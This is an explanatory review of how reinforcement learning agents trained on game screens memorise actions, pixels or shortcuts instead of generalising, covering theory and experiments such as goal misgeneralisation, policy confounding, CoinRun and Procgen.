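# Memorised pixels or learned objects: generalisation in reinforcement learning and the choice of input

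## How agents learn from screen images, and what it means to generalise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers often test agents on video games, because a game supplies a screen, a small set of buttons and a running score. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that masters ten levels of a game and often fails badly on the eleventh. We can't tell from its score on the first ten whether it learned how the objects on the screen behave or only what those levels looked like and which buttons worked there.

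### From screen to action

At each step of a game, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of the screen or a list of objects. It then chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. The underlying state is the set of facts that determine what happens next in the game, such as positions and speeds. These facts are the same however the game displays them.

A small invented game will serve as the example. The screen shows an eight-by-eight grid with wallpaper behind it. Each play of the game is called an episode. The player starts in the bottom left corner and moves one square at a time. Reaching the key ends the episode and earns a reward of 1, the only reward in the game. The episode also ends after fifty steps, which are counted in the corner of the screen. A lamp hangs in the square above the key, and each level has its own wallpaper, but neither affects the game.

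The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the episode. Researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1 and call the total the return:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a key reached on the seventh step is worth about 0.94 at the start, so quick routes give a slightly higher return than slow ones. The policy is the function that maps observations to actions, and training adjusts it to raise the average return.

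Most work on screen images uses a neural network as the policy, and the usual input format comes from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013). They shrank each frame of an Atari game to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the last four. The stack shows which way a ball is moving, which a single frame cannot. It went into a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so a filter tuned to a certain edge or blob responds to it anywhere on the screen. Later layers combined the responses and produced one output for each possible action.

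Their algorithm, DQN (deep Q-network), trains the network to estimate the return that would follow each action. It moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the highest estimate for the next step, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The other algorithm that recurs in this literature is PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO collects a batch of play, then makes several passes over it to raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability too far at once.

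Neither algorithm identifies the objects for the network. The network is guided only by the reward, so it can learn to rely on any pattern of pixels that correlates with high reward. There are many such patterns because a stack of four frames contains 28,224 numbers, while the Atari console that produced them has only 128 bytes of working memory.

### Levels, seeds and the generalisation gap

A level is one fixed instance of a game, with its own layout and appearance. In most current experiments, a program generates levels from numbered seeds, and the same seed always gives the same level. Generators such as CoinRun and the Procgen suite can supply as many levels as an experiment needs, so the experimenter can set some aside. Held-out levels are levels from the same generator that the agent never met in training. In *Stack more levels*, for example, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained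 Super Mario agents on pools of between 100 and 50,000 generated levels and kept 1,000 others for testing.

A zero-shot test puts the agent on new levels, or in an altered game, with no further training. The survey by Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual measure of the result:

generalisation gap = average return on training levels − average return on held-out levels

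The generalisation gap can be misleading on its own, because an agent that presses buttons at random does equally badly on training and test levels and so has a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents primarily by their return on the test levels, with the gap as a supplement.

### Why researchers long tested agents on their training games

Researchers in the rest of machine learning routinely split data into a training set and a test set. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, which introduced the software that made Atari games a standard benchmark, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) applied this split to whole games. They tuned their methods on five games and tested them on fifty others, training a new agent on each game for 5,000 episodes and then scoring it over 500 more episodes of the same game. This was a sound test of their claim that one learning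 algorithm can master many games, but it did not test whether a trained agent could cope with a level it had never seen.

The practice also suited an older aim of the field, to build agents that keep getting better at their task with experience. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) even recommended dropping the separate evaluation phase and reporting the average score over the last episodes of training.

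By 2018, researchers were criticising the habit of testing agents on the same levels they had trained on. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), which introduced a benchmark built on the Sonic the Hedgehog games, described it as a tendency to "train on the test set". Cobbe and colleagues noted that, as a side effect, deep reinforcement learning made little use of regularisation, techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, presumably because they bring no visible benefit when training and test levels are the same. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, still describe the habit as typical of the field's benchmarks, and Arimura and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism.

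### Four policies with the same training score

Suppose the key game has three training levels, with striped, dotted and checked wallpaper. The generator can put the key on any square except the start and the top row. In these three levels the key happens to lie five squares to the right of the start, at heights of two, four and six squares. Four quite different policies take a shortest route to the key in all three levels, so their returns are identical.

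The replay policy presses right five times and then up until the episode ends. The only part of the picture it uses is the step counter. This is action-sequence memorisation, which means repeating a learned series of actions with little or no use of the observation. Moving the starting square one place to the right reveals the memorisation, because the player then climbs the wrong column.

An agent could do well at Atari games by memorising a sequence of actions, since each game started in the same state and the same actions always led to the same outcome. Machado and colleagues showed this with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence of actions and replays the best one found so far. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN. They then introduced "sticky actions", which make the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead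 of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

Agents can develop a milder form of the same dependence through their own routines. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) built a maze in which a coloured signal at the start indicates which of two goals at the far end is correct. A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so its position soon carries the same information as the signal, and it no longer needs to remember the colour. When the experimenters added a patch of ice that pushed agents from one path to the other, the agents could no longer pick the correct goal. On-screen timers and the agent's posture can serve the same purpose as position, because they show how far a familiar episode has run.

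The wallpaper policy ties a destination to each background. On stripes it goes to the square five across and two up, on dots to the square five across and four up, and so on. It doesn't use the pixels that show the key. This is pixel memorisation, which means tying actions to the particular images of the training levels. Putting new wallpaper on a training level exposes it, because the policy has no destination for that background. It is also observational overfitting, which means relying on features that change between levels but don't affect how the game works. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies backgrounds that correlate with progress through a level. It traces the problem to the mismatch between a large observation and a small underlying state, which allows many solutions that fit the training levels but fail elsewhere.

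The lamp policy goes to the square below the lamp. The lamp's position is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what makes the action right. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which applies it to any decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. By that broader definition, the replay and wallpaper policies use shortcuts too. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates them from the lamp policy, which memorises nothing about any single level. The policy's one rule works on every level as long as the lamp stays with the key, but fails if the lamp is moved to the opposite corner.

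The key policy finds the key and goes there. It alone has the rule that holds in every version of the game.

| Policy | Training levels | Start moved one square right | New wallpaper on an old level | Lamp moved away from key | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | reaches key | fails | reaches key | reaches key | reaches key in 1 of 5 |
| Wallpaper | reaches key | reaches key | fails | reaches key | fails |
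| Lamp | reaches key | reaches key | reaches key | fails | reaches key |
| Key | reaches key | reaches key | reaches key | reaches key | reaches key |

The key can lie on 55 squares, and the replay policy's route crosses 11 of them, so it succeeds by luck on a fifth of held-out levels. Ignoring the discount, its average return drops from 1 on training levels to 0.2 on held-out levels, a generalisation gap of 0.8. The lamp policy has a gap of zero because the generator hangs a lamp above every key in both training and held-out levels. Testing on held-out levels can therefore reveal memorisation, but not a shortcut that the generator itself builds in. To detect that kind of shortcut, someone has to change the game, as Blüml and colleagues do with Atari games.

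The distinction is less clear in real networks than in the table. A network that detects the key by its contrast with striped wallpaper may miss it against a new pattern, so a lower score after the wallpaper changes does not by itself prove memorisation.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on generated video-game levels in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The agents' running and jumping skills had generalised, but they had learned to pursue the wrong goal.

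### Which policy training produces

Training on reward cannot distinguish between policies that earn the same reward, so it can favour the key policy over the lamp policy only if the two behave differently in some training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these distinguishing levels. In one of its examples, an agent in a maze earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key, but might learn to collect keys for their own sake. With three keys and ten chests, this mistake has little effect on the return, because the agent needs nearly every key anyway. With ten keys and three chests, collecting every key requires long detours that lower the return.

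Langosco and colleagues found that agents became much better at pursuing the coin when it was placed at random in just 2% of training levels. Agents needed more variation in the maze experiment, where the target was a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, they learned to go to the corner. When it was scattered over a region around the corner, they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

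If no training level separates two cues, the agent's later behaviour depends on which cue its network learns more readily. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained convolutional agents to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape, then offered them pairs of other objects in new mazes. The agents tended to choose by shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The two experiments used different images and objects, and Brown and Young found that some shapes and colours influence choices more than others, so there is probably no general ranking of colour and shape.

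The question is when training selects the policy that locates the key, and whether the form of the input can make it do so. An agent that received a list of objects and their positions instead of the picture would have no wallpaper to memorise. But the list would still include the lamp unless someone removed it, and pressing right five times and then up would still solve all three training levels.

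## Theory: why memorising solves a small training set

With only three levels of the key game, four quite different policies can score perfectly, and many more can when the input is a screen image. Theoretical work on memorisation is about which of these policies ordinary training produces and how many levels are needed to rule out the wrong ones.

### The fixed and changing parts of an observation

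*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* keeps the game itself fixed and changes only how each level displays it. The agent's observation o is

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the underlying state and θ identifies the level. The function f produces the part of the picture that follows the same rules on every level, such as the player and the monsters. The function g_θ produces the part that changes with the level, such as scenery and textures, and h combines the two parts. In the key game, f produces the player, the key and the lamp, while g_θ produces the wallpaper.

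The changing part can still carry useful information within a level. In a side-scrolling game, the scenery slides backwards as the player runs forwards, so a policy can track the player's progress from the clouds alone. But a rule learned from one level's clouds fails on a level with different clouds. The scheme grew out of a Sonic agent that relied on scenery and the on-screen timer.

If levels differ only in appearance, as the scheme assumes, a policy that uses only f(s) earns the same return on every level, so its generalisation gap is zero. Most generated games also vary the layout, which an agent can memorise too. The scheme also leaves out the lamp policy, since f draws the lamp the same way on every level.

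### Why training spreads weight over irrelevant inputs

An invented numerical example shows how training leads a model to use the changing part. It is a curve-fitting problem with squared error, far simpler than full reinforcement learning.

Suppose the policy's output is a weighted sum of 101 inputs, and the right output is always 1. One informative input equals 1 on every level. The other 100 are nuisance inputs, each either +1 or −1, and every level has its own pattern of signs. To keep the arithmetic simple, the patterns of any two training levels agree on exactly half the nuisance inputs, which makes them orthogonal.

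The rule that works on every level puts a weight of 1 on the informative input and 0 on the rest. But with a single training level, infinitely many other weightings also give an output of 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to its input and the remaining error. All 101 inputs have the same size, so weights that start at zero all grow at the same rate. Training stops when each weight reaches a size of 1/101, and the informative input then supplies about 1% of the output.

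This solution is the minimum-norm fit, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Its form for m levels follows from symmetry. Each level adds some amount c times its own inputs to the weights. The informative input is 1 on every level, so its weight is mc. On any training level, the output is mc from the informative input plus 100c from that level's own sign pattern, while the other patterns cancel out. Setting the total to 1 gives c = 1/(m + 100), so

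weight on the informative input = m/(m + 100)

| Training levels | Weight on the informative input | Average squared error on training levels | Average squared error on new levels with random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/101 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |

The policy trained on one level has a perfect training score, but on new levels it is barely better than a policy that always outputs zero, which would have an error of 1. Even a hundred training levels move the informative weight only halfway to its correct value. Adding one more level usually brings it the rest of the way, because there are then as many independent conditions as weights, and only the correct rule satisfies them all.

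With k nuisance inputs instead of 100, the formula becomes m/(m + k). Removing all the nuisance inputs makes k zero, so a single level is enough. This is the theoretical case for simplifying an agent's input. It depends on knowing which inputs are nuisances and removing them without losing the informative one.

### The result for linear control

The paper proves a similar result for a simple linear quadratic regulator, a type of control problem, and then measures the effect in a harder one. In a linear quadratic regulator, the state is a list of numbers, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and the agent tries to minimise a cost based on squared states and actions. The policy is a matrix that multiplies the observation.

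The observation contains two scrambled copies of the state. The first, f(s), uses the same scrambling on every level, while the second, g_θ(s), uses a scrambling that depends on the level number. By default, f(s) has 100 numbers and g_θ(s) has 1,000.

Either copy is enough to recover the state, so on a single training level the policy can take a share α of the correct action from the fixed copy and the remaining 1 − α from the level's own copy. Every value of α gives perfect behaviour on that level, but only α = 1 works on all levels.

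In the one-step version, the agent acts once and tries to bring the state to zero. Gradient descent fails to find the general rule for two reasons. The first, as in the invented example, is that the minimum-norm fit splits the weight between the two copies. With m training levels whose scramblings are orthogonal to one another, the fixed copy gets m/(m + 1) of its correct weight, which is one half after one level and 10/11 after ten. The weight approaches its correct value in far fewer levels than in the invented example because the two copies have equal overall strength, whereas the 100 nuisance inputs had a hundred times the squared size of the informative one.

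The second reason is that networks normally start from random weights. Each training step changes the weights only along directions that occur in the training observations. Any part of the starting weights outside those directions doesn't affect training performance, so gradient descent never corrects it. Observations from a new level contain new directions, and the uncorrected random weights then disturb the action. Training on more levels covers more directions and leaves less of the random weights uncorrected.

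In the multi-step problem, the measured gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of nuisance dimensions, which the one-step formula does not predict. The paper suggests that gradient descent tends to reach worse solutions in the multi-step problem when the observation contains more nuisance dimensions.

Adding more linear layers to the policy, or widening them, reduced the generalisation gap, even though a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single matrix can. The extra layers must have changed which solution training reached among those that fit the training data, an effect known as implicit regularisation. Bounds from supervised learning theory did not explain the result, and some rose steeply with depth while the measured gap fell.

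### What networks can memorise from the changing part alone

If extra layers can reduce memorisation, a bigger network need not memorise more. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* tests this by giving convolutional networks only g_θ(s), shown as an image. With f hidden, the network has no rule to learn that works across levels, so it can do well on several levels only by memorising how each one displays the state.

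The test compared three networks on a linear control problem. NatureCNN, a small network of the type used with DQN, has about 600,000 parameters (adjustable weights) and could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA, a deeper network with 622,000 parameters, could memorise two levels but not five. IMPALA-LARGE, which is deeper still and has 823,000 parameters, could not memorise two. The networks that memorised fewer levels generalise better. IMPALA-LARGE does best and NatureCNN worst, both on CoinRun and on simulated-robot tasks displayed through f and g_θ together.

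The paper attributes the result to implicit regularisation from residual blocks, groups of layers whose input is added back to their output. The first two networks are almost equal in size, so the difference in their results must come mainly from their architecture. The test doesn't fully explain the failure, because a deep network may be biased against memorising or may just be hard to train on such unnatural images. The robot tasks are some evidence against the second explanation, because all three networks reached the maximum training reward there when f was visible.

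These experiments also use a very simple h, which puts the fixed and changing parts side by side. Penalising the weights applied to the changing half would therefore solve the problem. In a real game, however, the scenery surrounds the objects and moves with them, so no fixed set of weights applies only to the background. The experiments don't show whether larger networks also help with methods such as DQN.

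### When the best training policy is the wrong one to learn

The linear results explain why training can miss the rule that works on every level. A small training set also contains too little information for the agent to identify that rule. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that the best policy for the training levels can therefore differ from the best policy for an agent that is unsure about new levels.

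Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, or it can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time. With enough practice the robot can read every training map perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking is the better strategy in new zoos, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

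The map shows where the otters are, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense, but the robot is uncertain how to read a new map. Ghosh and colleagues treat this uncertainty as a hidden part of the decision problem. Many possible environments are consistent with what the agent saw in training. They imagine that one of these is secretly drawn at the start of each test episode, and that the agent has to act without knowing which. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that affects the outcome, and "epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from the agent's limited knowledge.

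Write D for the evidence from training, M for a possible environment and J_M(π) for the return of policy π in M. The policy's return in the imagined game is

J(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

which is the average of its returns over the possible environments, weighted by how probable each is given the evidence. This equals the expected return at test time, provided that the probabilities assigned before training were right.

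The best policy in this game may need memory, even when the best policy for each separate environment needs none. Ghosh and colleagues showed this with FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees one picture and keeps guessing its category, losing a point for each wrong guess, until it is right or reaches a limit of twenty steps. A DQN agent trained on 10,000 pictures gave the same answer at every step, so when its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it kept repeating that guess. An agent that ruled out wrong answers and tried the next most likely one performed equally well in training but better on new pictures.

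An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a picture shows a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2. An agent that always guesses "shirt" makes twenty mistakes a fifth of the time, or four on average. An agent that guesses "shirt" first and rules out wrong answers averages 0.2. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, in proportion to the square root of each label's probability. It then guesses "shirt" two thirds of the time and, ignoring the step limit, averages 0.8 mistakes.

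The best choice under uncertainty can even be an action that is suboptimal in every possible environment. Suppose two environments are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third always earns 0. The third action is not the best in either environment, but it is the best choice for an agent that can't tell them apart and has no memory, because each of the others loses half a point on average.

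The key game has the same structure, since its training levels don't show whether the key or the lamp matters. On a new level that separates them, a sensible agent would go to one and then, if the episode continued, to the other. Fifty steps are enough for both trips. An agent never learns to make the second trip in ordinary training, because the first one always succeeds.

An object list that included the lamp would not remove this uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues argue more generally that a better representation cannot fully solve a problem caused by limited evidence.

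Their practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random subsets of the training levels and penalises disagreement between them. With 200 training levels, it earned higher test returns than PPO on three of four Procgen games and matched it on the fourth. This supports the theory only loosely because, as they acknowledge, four policies crudely approximate the full range of possible environments. The theory's predictions also depend on which environments a neural network in effect treats as probable, and the theory does not identify them.

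### Correlations that the agent creates itself

Some misleading patterns, such as wallpaper and lamps, come with the levels. An agent can also create others by settling into a routine. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, and the maze with the patch of ice is an example.

Their definition compares two ways of arriving in a situation. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the agent's policy actually uses. The policy π confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

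R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch occurs in the predicted next state. The left side is the reward that follows action a when the agent has arrived by its usual route. The "do" on the right means that someone sets Φ(s) directly, so that the agent might have arrived by any route. If the two sides differ, the agent is relying on a regularity that its own behaviour maintains.

One example is a corridor task called Key2Door. In the version in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), the agent has to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other. It observes its location and whether it holds the key. Training always starts near the key, so a competent agent always has the key by the time it reaches the door. It can therefore ignore whether it holds the key and act on location alone. An agent that does this will fail if it starts next to the door, because it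 tries the door without the key and earns nothing.

The agent's input in this task is only a location and one yes-or-no value. Both matter, and there is no scenery to memorise. In another task, Diversion, the input is eight binary digits giving the agent's column and row. The trained agent always travels along the top row, so it can learn to ignore the row digits, and it fails when an obstacle forces it onto the bottom row. Removing irrelevant inputs therefore does not prevent policy confounding, because the agent can also learn to ignore a relevant one.

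Suau and colleagues tracked how the agent lost its correct dependence on the signal during training in the maze. They switched the colour of the remembered signal and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps the signal had a strong influence near the goals, where the agent needs it. By 100,000 steps, as the agent's route became fixed, that influence had disappeared and the signal mattered mainly at the start.

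The variety of experience in the training data made a large difference. PPO learns only from recent play, and its performance on the altered tasks fell once the agent had settled on a route. DQN learns from a store of past play, which includes routes from earlier policies, and it did well on both the original and altered tasks. When the experimenters cut the store from 100,000 steps to 10,000, DQN also got worse in the altered maze. Replacing a fifth of PPO's actions with random ones prevented its decline in the maze but not in Key2Door.

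Suau later traced part of PPO's difficulty to a detail of how programmers usually implement it. PPO weights its updates by the advantage of an action, which is the return after taking it minus the average return expected from that situation. Suppose that the estimate of the average uses only the agent's location. Suau proves that the advantage of acting in a particular state then contains the factor

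1 − (probability of that state and action, given the location)

so common experiences have a small effect on the policy and rare ones a large effect. In Key2Door, an agent that picks the best action 90% of the time has the key on 99.9% of its visits to the square by the door. Moving to the door with the key has an advantage of only 0.006, while doing so without the key has an advantage of −0.994. The rare failure thus counts about 165 times as much per occurrence, which helps keep the agent attentive to the key.

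Most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, and according to Suau this cancels the effect. In the experiments, PPO handled the altered version of Key2Door only without the rescaling. The evidence comes from three small grid worlds designed to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusion about larger tasks.

None of these theories predicts in general which cue a network will adopt when several fit the training data. Brown and Young note that how readily a network picks up each cue might matter less with much longer training. The maze result shows that longer training can also do harm if the agent keeps repeating the same route.

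### Missing information and misused information

An agent can fail on a new level because its network has discarded the key's position, or because it has kept the position but acts on something else. To separate these two causes, *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) divides the agent into a recognition part ρ, which turns the image into a shorter description, and a decision part π, which chooses an action from that description.

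Regret is the difference between the best possible return V* and the return the agent actually earns, V(ρ, π). It splits into two terms:

recognition regret = V* − (best return that any decision part could earn with ρ)

decision regret = (best return that any decision part could earn with ρ) − V(ρ, π)

To apply this to generalisation, Hüyük and colleagues first test the trained agent in the new environment. Next they keep its recognition part and retrain only the decision part there, and the improvement estimates the decision regret. Finally they retrain the whole agent there, and any further improvement estimates the recognition regret.

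The first example uses small Minigrid mazes in which the agent must pick up a key and unlock a door. The door can be in one of three places, and during training its colour always matches its place: red in the north, green in the centre and blue in the south. In the test mazes, every door and key is grey. Three agents received differently filtered images. All three did almost perfectly in training, but only the one that never saw the colours succeeded in the test.

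| What the agent saw | Total regret in test | Recognition regret | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Colours hidden | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Door position hidden by false doors | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

The agent with the full image had mostly kept the information it needed, along with colours it didn't need. Hüyük and colleagues call such a representation over-specific. The agent's decision part treated a grey door as a new situation, even when the door was in a familiar place. The agent that couldn't pick out the true door had learned to use colour instead. Its representation was under-specific, meaning that it lacked information the task requires, and retraining the decision part could not restore that information. The full-image agent's results varied considerably between training runs, so its exact split between the two problems is uncertain.

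The second example is a version of the Atari game Pong that always plays out the same way and ends after the first point. The experimenters added a frame-counter bar and distracting images generated from the game state. An agent that saw only the frame counter almost matched the others in training by learning when to make each move. On new starting positions, its total regret was 0.95, of which 0.74 was recognition regret, because the frame counter does not show where the ball is.

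An agent that saw everything also failed on new starting positions, with a regret of 0.66, but nearly all of that was decision regret. Its recognition part still represented the game well enough for the agent to play, and retraining the decision part alone recovered almost all of the loss. An agent that saw the playing field without the counter or the distractions had almost no regret in either kind of test.

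These results suggest a simple remedy: shortening an over-specific representation could leave less room for irrelevant detail. Hüyük and colleagues tried this in the mazes by reducing the number of channels in the recognition part's output from 64. Decision regret fell, but total regret did not improve. Recognition regret rose because limiting how much information a network can keep does not determine which information it keeps, and the smaller network kept the colour and lost the door's position.

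The method diagnoses a failure only after it has happened, and it requires retraining in the environment where the agent failed. It also doesn't explain why training produced one kind of representation instead of the other. The experimenters who chose the successful filters already knew what was irrelevant in each game. With the false doors, the choice was wrong, and the filter hid the door's position and left the colour as the only guide.

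## Experiments that vary the number of training levels

To measure memorisation without knowing which parts of the picture are irrelevant, an experimenter can train separate agents on different numbers of levels and test them all on levels that none of them has seen. Before this became common, researchers tried an easier test. They added randomness to the training game, expecting an agent that had memorised its way through to fail.

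### Playing well without looking at the screen

The Brute algorithm was one reason to add randomness. It stores a tree of the actions it has taken and the observations that followed. If the same actions always lead to the same outcome, trying an action once at any point in the tree is enough to show what it does there. The Brute repeats the actions on the branch with the highest total reward and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better branch.

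Machado and colleagues cite an early evaluation in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games. Their own tests on five games gave mixed results. The Brute averaged 1,432 points in Space Invaders, where DQN averaged 673, but only 1.1 in Freeway, where DQN averaged 32.2.

Researchers tried several remedies. With random idle starts, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps at the beginning of a test episode. With human starts, the episode begins from a position taken from a person's game. Both change only the starting state, so the rest of the game is as predictable as before. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well with either, and that idle steps have no effect in Freeway.

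Sticky actions disturb the whole episode, so a long memorised sequence soon no longer matches the state of the game. As in Asterix, the Brute's average score fell sharply in Space Invaders, to 148, while DQN's barely changed, at 687. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turned sticky actions on by default.

DQN's steady score is good evidence that it was not replaying a sequence. But an agent could also score steadily by memorising what to do in each familiar picture, so the score is not evidence that DQN had learned how the objects behave.

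### Mazes that agents can only memorise

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether added randomness exposes this other kind of memorisation. Their agents moved through grid mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones, for a maximum total of 2.1 per maze. In the simplest type of maze, the best convolutional agents reached this maximum on their training mazes, whether there were 10 or 10,000. On new mazes they averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

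To remove the rule that the agents could have learned, the experimenters then flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes with a probability of up to one half. The maze's number determined the flips, so they were the same on every visit. At one half, an object's type does not predict its reward, and an agent can score well only by remembering which objects are good in which maze. The agents still earned 2.1 in training on 100 such mazes, 2.0 on 1,000 and 1.2 on 10,000. On test mazes, where no rewards were flipped, they averaged below zero.

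Random starting positions and sticky actions during training did little to prevent memorisation. Test scores on ordinary mazes improved slightly, but the agents could still fit randomised mazes almost perfectly. Adding the same randomness at test time did not reveal memorisation either. Agents trained on only 10 mazes did badly on new mazes, but kept their high scores when tested on the training mazes with sticky actions, random starts or both.

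The agents had evidently memorised what to do at each place in each maze, rather than at each step of the episode. If a sticky action leaves such an agent a square off course, it continues from there. In the key game, sticky actions would expose the replay policy but not the wallpaper policy, which can reach its memorised square from anywhere on the grid.

The type of network also affected how well agents generalised. After training on 1,000 ordinary mazes, the convolutional agents scored 2.0 on new ones, while agents with a fully connected network, which has no shared filters, scored 1.6. A larger convolutional network was better than either at memorising 10,000 randomised mazes, with a training score of 1.6 against 1.2 and 1.3, yet it also scored 2.0 on new mazes after training on 1,000 ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generalisation depends on how well the network matches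 the task. A convolutional filter responds to an object the same way wherever it lies, and in the ordinary mazes an object's value doesn't depend on its location either.

### From one level to thousands

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) first trained agents on a single level. In one of their games, which copies the dungeons of *The Legend of Zelda*, the player fetches a key and leaves through a door without being killed by enemies. Agents trained on one human-made level of this game averaged 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level, but −0.45, −0.53, 0.07 and −0.58 on the other four human-made levels. An agent pressing buttons at random did better on three of those four.

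Agents can overfit to a level generator as well as to individual levels. Agents trained on four of the human-made levels averaged 1.91 on the fifth. After the same amount of training on a constant supply of generated levels, agents averaged −0.62 on that fifth level, but 3.56 on new generated levels, where the maximum was 6.87. In a version of the game Frogger, agents trained on generated levels of gradually rising difficulty won 57% of hard generated levels and none of the human-made ones.

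Cobbe and colleagues used CoinRun, the game in which an agent runs and jumps to a coin at the right-hand end, to measure how the gap shrinks as training levels are added. They trained two kinds of network, NatureCNN with three convolutional layers and IMPALA with fifteen, for 256 million steps each. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents solved.

| Training levels | NatureCNN, training | NatureCNN, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
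|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues describe the overfitting as substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. That description fits the small network, but the deeper network's gap between training and test scores had nearly closed by 4,000 levels. The small network's gap narrowed partly because its training score fell by ten points as the number of levels increased.

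They then held the training set at 500 levels and tried several kinds of regularisation. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, raised test scores, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised them by less. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, also helped, as did a form of Cutout, which covers random rectangles of the picture with random colours. Combining Cutout, batch normalisation and L2 was only slightly better than using one of them, which suggests that they address much the same problem.

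Randomness in the agent's actions helped more than any of these. The experimenters either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or increased PPO's entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the choice of action uncertain. These agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as most of the others, so the comparison is not quite even. In the maze study, by contrast, randomness barely helped. Cobbe and colleagues expected its effect to vary widely between games.

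In a third game, RandomMazes, each cell is a wall, an empty space, the goal or the agent, and the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. There is no scenery to memorise, and the view is always centred on the agent. Even so, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of them but only 68% of new ones. The gap was still about 12 points at 16,000 mazes and closed only at around 128,000. The agents had a memory, which they needed in order to explore, and they could use it to recognise a familiar maze from its walls. Hiding the background or measuring positions from the player would not have removed that possibility.

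### Procgen and its current use

A result from one or two games might depend on peculiarities of those games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) therefore introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Procgen is a suite of 16 games, including a revised CoinRun, with generated levels that vary in layout, textures and object placement. They trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found strong overfitting to small sets in almost every game. Closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels.

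In many of the games, training scores also rose once the training set passed a certain size. In supervised learning, training scores usually fall as the set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. The Procgen paper attributes the rise to the easy levels that a large set contains, since what an agent learns on those helps it with harder ones.

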